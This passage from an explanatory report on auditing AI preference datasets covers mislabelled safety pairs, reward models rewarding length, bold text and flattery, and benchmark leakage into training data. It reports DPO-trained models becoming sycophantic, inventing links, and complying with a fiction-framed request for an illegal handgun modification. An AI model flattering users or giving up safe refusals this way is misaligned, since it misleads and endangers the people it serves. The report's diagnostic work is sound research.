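This defence is stronger for Anthropic than for later users of the data. *DOG-DPO* (2026) used the first batch of harmlessness data for safety training and described it as reflecting a model's ability to refuse harmful requests or offer safe alternatives. By the audit's count, only about one in eight chosen conversations fits that description.

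### Adding absolute labels

An auditor can ask reviewers which answer in each pair is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable. For the harmlessness data, the auditor can then sort the pairs into four groups based on which answers are acceptable.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|
| acceptable | harmful | a clear safety preference |
| acceptable | acceptable | a difference in quality or style |
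| harmful | harmful | which answer is worse, but nothing worth imitating |
| harmful | acceptable | the wrong lesson, since the label is probably reversed |

HH-RLHF also contains pairs in which the preferred answer is the more harmful one. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) presents a method for finding records whose labels conflict with those of similar records. The method flagged 8,500 training records, about 5% of the total, and a language model then compared each with the similar record that contradicted it most. This turned up 3,873 flawed records, including some in which the rater had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal, which is wrong even as a relative judgement. The language model identified the flagged record as the flawed one in 32% of cases, compared with 15% for records picked at random, so the method found faults more efficiently than chance.

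Some newer datasets include absolute labels. PKU-SafeRLHF marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and *Suan* (2026) describes a training format that keeps both marks alongside the preference. *DOG-DPO* instead builds its PKU-SafeRLHF pairs from the field that records which of the two answers is safer. Such comparisons can favor an answer that is still unsafe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the chosen answers in the paper's 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs to be unsafe.

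In the same paper, a strict filter removed 92% of the HH-RLHF pairs. It kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 3,969 of 49,388, mainly because 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Only 6.6% of the chosen answers were unsafe, but this doesn't contradict the 43.7% in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Anthropic's harmlessness data has only about 45,000 rows, so the 49,388 pairs must include helpfulness pairs, in which the rejected answer is usually just less useful.

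People also find absolute judgements difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues describe two prompts, one rated 100 for harm and the other 0, that both ask how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power while overriding its alarms or automatic shutdown. Chehbouni and colleagues disagreed on roughly three conversations in ten, even though they had only three categories to choose from. Absolute labels therefore need a written definition of harm as well as repeated ratings.

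## Testing whether length, format or flattery predicts the label

A model can learn the wrong lesson from a label even when the label favors the better answer. In the vitamin D example, GPT-4 marked the short reply down for lacking detail. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to include useful detail, or it may just learn to write more. In the second case, length is a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label without measuring what the raters had to judge. Formatting and flattery can also be shortcuts.

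### Predicting labels from length

The simplest test uses only the length of the answers. The auditor counts the words in both answers, predicts that the longer one is "chosen" and records how often the prediction is right. Counting words takes very little compute, so the auditor can test every pair instead of a sample. In HH-RLHF, the count should cover only the final answers, because including the conversation they share makes large relative differences look small.

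The result is a baseline for judging reward models. Suppose the longer answer wins 62 of 100 pairs and a reward model picks the winner in 70. The model gets 20 more pairs right than a coin toss would, but only 8 more than always choosing the longer answer.

This doesn't prove that the model relies on length, because it may be right on different pairs than a rule that always picks the longer answer. The auditor can test this by scoring the model separately on the 62 pairs where the longer answer won and the 38 where the shorter one won. A model that gets 60 of the 62 right but only 10 of the 38 is mostly following length. A model that gets 43 of the 62 and 27 of the 38 is about 70% accurate on both, so length explains little of its success.

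*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether length predicts the label in three datasets and trained a reward model on each.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer wins | Reward model is right | Lead over length, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 5.8 |
| Stack | votes on technical questions | 59.6% | 70% | 10.4 |
| RLCD | one answer written to be worse | 63.1% | 80% | 16.9 |

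A reward model can learn a much stronger length bias than its training labels contain. WebGPT's labels favour the longer answer only slightly, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason by tracking the models' confidence in each training pair. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, while the strong predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer.

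Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data by removing pairs until the longer answer was preferred half the time at each size of length difference. This nearly eliminated the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but on RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Accuracy fell on all three, to 52.6%, 61.9% and 73.1%. Some of that loss is unavoidable if the test pairs still favour long answers, because a model that ignores length loses the accuracy it gained from favouring them.

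Another experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models trained this way beat their starting versions in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% with real reward models. LLM judges decided these comparisons and may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52%. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers too.

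The datasets that auditors examine most often also have this imbalance. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred answers in binarized UltraFeedback average 198 words and rejected answers 175, a difference of 13%. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena battles, winning answers average 192 words and losing answers 160, a difference of 20%. These averages are weaker evidence than the length test, since a few very long winners could produce the gap.

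Some developers now limit length differences when they build a dataset. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of LLM-jp-4, a family of language models, dropped every pair in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This filter removes the largest differences, but longer answers can still win far more often than they lose in the remaining pairs, such as those with a 290-token answer and a 200-token one. The length test is therefore worth repeating on the filtered data.

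### Testing several features together

Long answers also tend to contain more lists, headings and facts, so the length test can't show which of these the raters liked. A regression on several features estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used one to look for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 helpfulness pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The regression then predicted the human label:

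P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how strongly that feature affects the choice. If α is 0.24, the feature raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and two such features raise it to 62%.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels on pairs it had not seen, almost matching the roughly 72% achieved by Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter preference model. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Its published effect combines separate features for explicit and implicit views, so it isn't strictly comparable with the effect of a single feature. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

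A coefficient can't show why raters chose an answer. Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them is often right too. The regression accounts for truthfulness separately, but the truthfulness ratings, like the features in SEAL, come from a language model's judgement. If GPT-4 overlooked some factual errors, the coefficient for agreement with the user may partly reflect accuracy. Length raises the same problem, since the extra length may come from a step that the other answer leaves out.

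### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment can test more directly whether a pattern causes a preference. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a pattern such as bold text, removed only that pattern, and had several models choose between the two versions. They made 200 pairs for each pattern. The table shows how often each model chose the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half.

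| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% |

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result. That standard is too strict for lists, which can make instructions easier to follow, but it is hard to see why bold text should decide 98% of choices between otherwise identical answers.

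These biases also weaken some other checks. ArmoRM, which supplied most of Skywork's labels, and FsfairX, which Djuhera and colleagues used to check labels, both chose the bold version more than 95% of the time. A label that wrongly rewards bold text could therefore pass a check by either model.

In the released datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels and Arena votes both favoured bold text and lists, though the differences were smaller in UltraFeedback. They suggest that rating four aspects separately kept GPT-4's ratings focused on content. That explanation works only if the pairs came from the average of the aspect ratings, but the most common binarized version uses the overall score.

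A dataset's averages are also an unreliable guide to a model's behaviour. In UltraFeedback, exclamation marks were slightly rarer in the preferred answers (22.5%) than in the others (24.0%), but Zephyr, which was trained on that dataset, chose the version with exclamation marks 72% of the time. Zephyr may have learned this preference from an earlier stage of training or from a small group of pairs.

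A dataset can look nearly balanced on average and still contain enough one-sided pairs to teach a reward model to prefer a format. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. The model chose the version with a list 51% of the time and the version with bold text 57.5% of the time. When they added pairs that always favored the formatted answer, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figures rose to 77.5% for lists and 88% for bold text.

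Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared a dataset's labels with the behaviour of models trained on it. In 2,500 pairs from version 0.2 of Skywork's collection, when only one answer used list-style formatting, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels as human choices, but if the sample is typical, most of them came from ArmoRM. List formatting neither helped nor hurt an answer under ArmoRM in the earlier experiment, so the structured answers may have been favoured because they were better.

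To isolate each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions in a pair were therefore rewrites, so traces of rewriting were less likely to affect only one of them. They made pairs for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much. The results for jargon and vagueness are stronger evidence of a fault, because the four reward models trained on Skywork's data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. They also disagreed on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. They chose flattery slightly less often than people did, but often in different conversations. General-purpose LLM judges had a clearer bias, choosing the flattering version about 75–85%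 of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

With 100 pairs per feature, the human choice rates have a margin of error of up to 10 points. The measure of disagreement also treats a tie among the human judges as a vote against the altered version, so a model that chose that version is counted as wrong even though people had no preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had one of these features added. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for structure and flattery. The researchers attribute this rise to overcorrection, since the original models had chosen structured answers no more often than people did and flattering answers somewhat less often.

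### Finding features automatically

An auditor can test only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds candidate features in the data. The method converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then breaks these differences into 32 recurring features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.

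For each feature, GPT-5 compares five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a description. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match the autoencoder's values. A regression then estimates how much each remaining feature affects the label, with the difference in length held constant.

The first steps don't use the labels, so an auditor can learn what a dataset can measure before looking at raters' preferences. If, in every pair, both answers refuse the request or neither does, the labels can't show whether raters prefer refusals.

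Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The table shows some of the results for Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | claims it can generate images | −3 | 9% |
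| Arena | avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |

The refusal result matters most for anyone training on Arena data. Movva and colleagues read pairs in which the refusal feature was strong and found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. HH-RLHF's labels favour refusals of violent and illegal requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets may train a model on contradictory preferences. The datasets also conflict over flippant jokes, which Arena voters tend to prefer but HH-RLHF's labels disfavour.

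A feature can also predict labels for reasons unrelated to its subject. In Community Alignment, a dataset about people's differing values, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The raters were probably not hostile to the environment, since 75% identified as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these pairs might still learn to avoid sustainability when a user asks about it, because training uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it influenced the raters.

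On average, the features captured about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. The rest may depend on details that short descriptions miss. Embeddings are also unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, so this method suits questions of tone and content better than questions of fact.

Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Arena labels where the refusal feature was strongest, to test whether that feature mattered in training. A reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Its accuracy on other skills stayed about the same.

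An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts language models to extract written principles from preference data. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. The same approach works on LLM judges, where *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares several methods and finds that sparse autoencoders recover substantially more interpretable features than the others.

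### Style control in the Arena

Arena votes rank models as well as train them, so a shortcut can also distort the leaderboard. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features to the usual Bradley-Terry formula: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For a battle between models A and B, the formula becomes

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

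The β terms are the models' strengths, and each γ is the effect of a style feature across all battles. Each z starts from the relative difference between the two answers:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

LMSYS then normalizes these values to make the features comparable. Because the differences are relative, 40 tokens against 20 is a large gap (0.33), while 520 against 500 is a small one (0.02).

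Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of battles between equally strong models with the same formatting. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers usually contain more lists, so this higher coefficient included some of the effect of length.

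The adjustment changed the overall ranking considerably in August 2024.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

ChatGPT-4o stayed first throughout. Claude 3 Opus gained more from adjusting for formatting than from adjusting for length, even though length matters more across all battles. The effect on a model depends on how its style differs from its opponents'.

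The main objection to controlling for style is that style can be part of quality. A reader comparing three phones, for example, may need a table. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. If a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, the formula may attribute that advantage to length and remove it from the model's score. The formula also treats length as having the same effect on every prompt, although extra words are more welcome in an essay than in a reply to a yes-or-no question.

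An adjusted score therefore estimates which model would win if the answers had the same length and formatting. This may be more useful than the original score for comparing the substance of two models' answers, but someone choosing a model for everyday conversation may reasonably want style to count. Publishing both scores lets readers see how much the adjustment changes the result. Neither score can correct for deliberately false votes.

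Arena later added the number of emojis and the answer's tone, as classified by one of Google's Gemini models. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also did so 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Those users wanted a harsh tone, so treating it only as style would remove part of the right answer.

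### Predicting what a model will learn

In 2026, researchers began testing whether features of preference data can predict a model's behaviour before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train the open Olmo models. They ran the answers through a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not had preference training and used a sparse autoencoder to identify features in its internal activity. They then measured how much more often each group of related features appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

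They then trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The differences in the data accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of those groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the R² of 0.9 is weaker evidence about requests unlike those in the dataset.

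The method flagged pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and the model became less safe after training, as predicted. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's account of its own researchers' work, traces many of these cases to requests framed as fiction. For example, the model refused to describe an illegal handgun modification for a supposed thriller before DPO, but tried to comply afterwards. Training also led it to add more links to answers on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented.

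The researchers also planted a known fault by rewriting 5% of the training examples to mention goblins. The model then mentioned them in about half of its answers, and several interventions greatly reduced this. In the paper's version of the test, the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples, so the test measures their ability to remove a known fault more than their ability to discover an unknown one. Goodfire sells a tool based on the method and acknowledges that its interventions only partly removed the invented links.

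A separate study, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, gives some support to this approach with an Olmo model instead of Llama. Sun, Conmy and Engels used only the dataset and the model's internal activity to predict how the values expressed by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct would change during DPO. Their predicted ranking of the changes had a correlation of 0.741 with the actual ranking, though this doesn't measure how well the method predicts the size of each change. They also found that safety-related values became weaker during DPO, which fits Goodfire's result. Ai2, which develops Olmo, notes that open access to every training stage lets researchers test such causes by experiment instead of guessing at them afterwards.

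Flattery was harder to detect from overall results. Goodfire expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic, but its general tests showed almost no change. The increase appeared in a narrow group of prompts in which users presented nonsensical physics ideas as profound. The original model answered these neutrally, while the trained one praised the user. Goodfire's interventions did not fully remove this behaviour either.

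## Searching for benchmark questions in the training data

Comparisons of preference datasets often depend on benchmark scores. Argilla compared Notus with Zephyr partly on TruthfulQA, and Skywork AI judged its collection mainly by RewardBench. These scores are hard to interpret if the training data contains the test's questions or answers, a problem called benchmark leakage, because a model may score well from memory.

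Test questions can enter a preference dataset when its makers take prompts directly from a test or merge in an older dataset without knowing that it contains test questions. They can also enter when a developer asks a language model for new prompts and it reproduces questions from a test it has memorized. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), names web scraping as the most common cause of leakage in general. Its examples of leakage include the mathematics collection NuminaMath, which overlaps with the MATH test, and UltraFeedback, which overlaps with TruthfulQA.

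### TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues disclosed in the UltraFeedback paper that they had included all of TruthfulQA's questions to collect ratings of truthfulness. They also noted that TruthfulQA's reference answers made it easier for GPT-4 to rate honesty. The labels on these prompts may therefore partly reproduce the test's answer key, which would be a more serious leak than the questions alone.

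Before releasing the data, Cui and colleagues searched it for leaked questions, but only those from AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. They looked for shared runs of 13 words, deleted 48 samples and advised users to check the data against any other tests they planned to use.

The 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT may contain more TruthfulQA questions, since people often try well-known test questions on chatbots. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, warns that collections of real chats such as ShareGPT and WildChat are likely to overlap with benchmarks. It found matches for 9.0% of JailbreakTrigger, a safety test, in the GPT-4 part of WildChat. Deleting only the rows credited to TruthfulQA would miss any copies from other sources, so an auditor should search all of UltraFeedback.

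The overlap drew attention in November 2023, when *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) reported finding TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback. The team had trained its Tülu 2 models on UltraFeedback, so it left TruthfulQA out of comparisons that included any model trained on that dataset. Lambert, a co-author, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that Tülu 2 and Zephyr had some of the best TruthfulQA results for models of their class.

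Argilla's Notus had the same problem. The company had corrected the scoring error but missed the test questions, as its developer advocate Berenstein (2024) later acknowledged in *From GPU-poor to data-rich*. A TruthfulQA question with a sensible label would not have stood out in the search that found the error.

Argilla later released a version without the TruthfulQA prompts, and Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* includes it. By then, other developers had trained models on the earlier copies. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a user named YodelJudo asked the makers of StableLM Zephyr 3B whether their model was affected too, since they had trained it on Hugging Face's binarized version.

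It is unclear how much the leak raised models' scores. But in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, truthfulness scores still rose by at least 11 points after training on a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions, so leaked questions probably don't explain all of the gains from the dataset. A direct test would be to train one model on the data with the TruthfulQA questions and another on the same data with those questions replaced by other prompts.

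Later mixtures show much less overlap. *SmolTulu* (2024) checked the preference data for Tülu 3, which also draws on UltraFeedback, and found matches for 0.61% of TruthfulQA. The highest match rate was 2.72%, for the trivia test PopQA.

### How Lambert searched Skywork's collection

Skywork AI did not knowingly take prompts from RewardBench. Lambert, who helps maintain the benchmark, found the overlap after learning that some of the benchmark's top-ranked reward models had been trained on the collection. He published his search on GitHub under his username, natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

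The script compares every RewardBench prompt with the first user message in every Skywork pair. It lists all runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words in each text and counts those that appear in both. One shared run is enough for a match. By default, the script's software library ignores capitalization, punctuation and one-character words. This helps the script catch reformatted copies, but two algebra problems can also match in full even if their single-digit numbers differ.

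The script also gives each match a score, which is the number of shared runs if no phrase repeats. A shared passage of seven words scores 1, and one of 13 words scores 28 because it contains many shorter runs. For a passage of *L* words, where *L* is at least 13, the score is 7*L* − 63. Lambert's three examples have scores of 2,128, 350 and 294, which correspond to shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words. The longest is a request to play a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Passages this long almost certainly have a common source, but a match with a score of 1 could easily be a coincidence.

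Lambert traced the problem to Magpie Ultra, a part of the collection whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B had written. In the Magpie method, a developer gives a chat model an empty conversation and lets it write the user's message. Lambert had not expected this to produce test questions, because the model isn't given any existing questions. His best guess was that Meta had trained Llama on some of the test questions.

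RewardBench takes some of its prompts from an older test called LLMBar, which took some of its own from Alpaca, a popular training set. Llama could have learned those prompts from Alpaca or a copy of it, even if Meta never trained on a test.

### How many of the 673 matches are leaks

The script matched 673 RewardBench prompts, or 22.5% of the benchmark's 2,985.

| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
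|---|---|
| Code, in six programming languages | 297 |
| Mathematics | 233 |
| Requests that a model should refuse | 65 |
| LLMBar | 36 |
| AlpacaEval | 32 |
| MT-Bench | 10 |

Mathematics and code account for 530 of the matches (79%). Each of the six programming languages has between 44 and 53 matches, which suggests that the same 50 or so problems matched in every language. If so, the 673 matches involve about 430 different questions. The script also searches each source in Skywork's collection separately and adds up the results, so it counts a prompt twice if it matches two sources. At most 22.5% of RewardBench prompts therefore have a match.

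RewardBench's final score is the average of its scores for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. All 530 mathematics and code matches are in the reasoning category, so they can affect only a quarter of the final score.

Some matches are probably stock phrases. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, searched for runs of eight tokens shared between its training data and seven benchmarks. It found only three, all common phrases in a set of mathematics problems, such as "find the value of x such that". Even when Skywork AI later used a 13-word rule on its newer data, about 23% of the flagged samples were false alarms.

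One remedy is to require a second sign of copying. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removes a prompt only if it is an exact copy of a test question or shares with one both a run of words and a specific detail, such as a name, a quoted title or a source document. This rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. It suits writing tasks better than mathematics, where a problem may contain no names.

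Liu and colleagues ran Lambert's script on their own Skywork collection and two other preference datasets. One of these, a mixture called Preference 700K that Dong and colleagues compiled, had even more matches than Skywork.

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts matched | Training prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
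| Skywork, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

For version 0.2, Liu and colleagues removed every Magpie Ultra pair with a match. This eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts but only 32% of the matches on the RewardBench side. If they counted both versions the same way, Magpie Ultra accounted for 213 of the original 673 matches, and the other 460 came from the rest of the collection. They describe the remaining matches as minor and probably harmless, but don't report how many of the 460 are real copies.

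The figures also imply that nearly 5,000 Magpie Ultra prompts matched only 213 RewardBench prompts, or about 23 per RewardBench prompt. Stock phrases could produce that pattern, as could a model that kept writing variations on a few memorized questions. Sorting the matches by score and reading some from the top, middle and bottom would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Why the scores rose after the cleanup

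Leaked questions do not appear to have inflated Skywork's results. Liu and colleagues retrained two reward models on version 0.2, which removed some of them, and both scores rose, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. In reasoning, where most of the matches were, the models gained 0.5 and 2.0 points. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference.

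Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences different from those RewardBench measures. The leak might also have had little effect on the scores for a simpler reason: Skywork's pairs had their own answers, so a familiar prompt wouldn't reveal which of RewardBench's two answers was right. In TruthfulQA's leak, by contrast, GPT-4 may have used the reference answers in its ratings.

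The experiment can't rule out a small effect. Liu and colleagues report one score for each model, and differences of half a point could come from random variation in training. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs. An auditor can check for an effect without retraining by comparing the original model's accuracy on matched and unmatched questions within each part of RewardBench. Matched questions may be easier for other reasons, so the auditor should also test a model that wasn't trained on the collection.

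### What word matching misses

A developer can keep a benchmark question from being found by a word-matching search of the training data by asking a language model to rephrase it. With multiple-choice questions, changing the order of the options or writing "a." instead of "A)" may be enough to hide some matches. Zhilin Wang raised these problems in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), after Skywork AI released its second series of reward models, which beat earlier models on seven benchmarks. The company had not released the training data, so Wang looked for an indirect test.

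In JudgeBench, a model has to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The knowledge section has 154 questions, each with an instruction to give the letter of the chosen option and then repeat it five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the answers. The answers still stated the chosen option, so a reward model that judged only correctness should have scored about the same.

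| Skywork reward model | Original score, % | After the change, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, "40M" | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Version 0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Version 0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The "40M" model lost 13.6 points (about 21 questions), while related models lost between seven and nine. It had been the best of the five, but after the change it scored below the ordinary V2 Llama model. Wang concluded that it was more closely fitted to JudgeBench's format than the others, and that training on benchmark data was a possible, but not definite, cause.

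The result is suggestive, but Wang is also the lead author of Nvidia's HelpSteer papers, whose data competes with Skywork's. All five models are Skywork's, so the test doesn't show how much this change normally affects a score. It also measures dependence on a format, which a model could learn without seeing any of the questions. Lambert similarly writes in his textbook that large swings in a model's score on altered benchmarks don't prove leakage.

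The "40M" model was trained on different data from the other models in the series, which might also explain the result. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, all the models learned from 26 million selected pairs, but this one also learned from pairs that the company had first discarded and then reversed. Those pairs could have contained JudgeBench material, or just many examples that rewarded answers for following formatting instructions.

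This difference also affects another of Wang's arguments. Wang suspected that Llama itself might have seen benchmark data, because the Llama model scored much higher than the Qwen model after training on the same pairs. But the gaps Wang cites, 13.4 points on the RM-Bench test and 10 on JudgeBench, match the scores of the "40M" model, which had the extra pairs. The gaps between the two models trained on the same data were 10.2 and 6.6 points.

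Skywork's paper describes two searches for leaked questions. In the first, the company used Lambert's script to remove any sample that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. The opening sentence of JudgeBench's repeated-letter instruction is 15 words long, so this filter should have removed every prompt that contained an exact copy, but rewritten versions could have passed.

The second search looked for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts. An LLM judge then reviewed the new matches, and the company reports that none was a real leak. Wang could not have taken this search into account, because the judge was a version of Qwen3 from late July 2025, after Wang's post. The search should catch many questions with reordered options, because the question itself still matches. But a thorough paraphrase may share no run of five words with the original, in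 which case it would not reach the judge. Outsiders can't repeat either search without the data.

### Searching by meaning

Newer methods look for similar meaning as well as identical words. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia first removed text that recurs throughout a dataset, such as standard instructions. It then measured what share of the 8- and 13-word sequences in each benchmark question also appeared in a training prompt. It also used a separate model to convert overlapping chunks of the question and the prompt into embeddings, then compared the embeddings, which can reveal paraphrases that share no long sequence of words.

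Two questions about the area of a triangle may have similar embeddings even if neither was copied from the other, so Nvidia sent likely matches to an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt and a benchmark question counted as a likely match if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.75 or if the prompt contained at least half of the question's word runs. The judge rated how serious each overlap was, and Nvidia removed only samples rated above a set level. An auditor who uses this method should also check some pairs just below the thresholds, because the judge doesn't rate them.

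Another approach is to choose benchmarks too new to have leaked. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trains on HelpSteer3, uses only benchmarks released no earlier than a month before its base model. The questions are therefore unlikely to be in the base model's original training data, but they could still be in preference data collected later.

### New questions in RewardBench 2

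Lambert and other researchers replaced RewardBench with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test built mostly from new questions. They took about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased chats that users had typed into WildChat, and wrote another 102 themselves. But the 450 safety prompts come from an existing dataset, CoCoNot.

The benchmark's prompts were checked against 20 widely used tests of language models to ensure that none overlapped. This keeps the benchmark separate from the tests that developers later run on finished language models. The check didn't cover the preference datasets used to train reward models, but those datasets were unlikely to contain prompts that had never been public.

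Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The drop isn't necessarily due to leakage, because the new test is also harder. Models have to pick the best of four answers instead of two, and some of the new sections test skills that the original didn't cover.

Skywork's older models allow a more useful comparison, because the company trained them on its collection before and after the cleanup.

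| Skywork model | Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | version 0.1 | 92.5 | 73.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | version 0.2 | 93.1 | 71.7 | −21.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | version 0.1 | 93.8 | 75.8 | −18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | version 0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | −19.0 |

The models trained on version 0.1 lost slightly less on new questions, when they should have lost more if the Magpie Ultra matches had greatly inflated the original scores. Together with the retraining results, this suggests that the leak had little effect on Skywork's position on the leaderboard.

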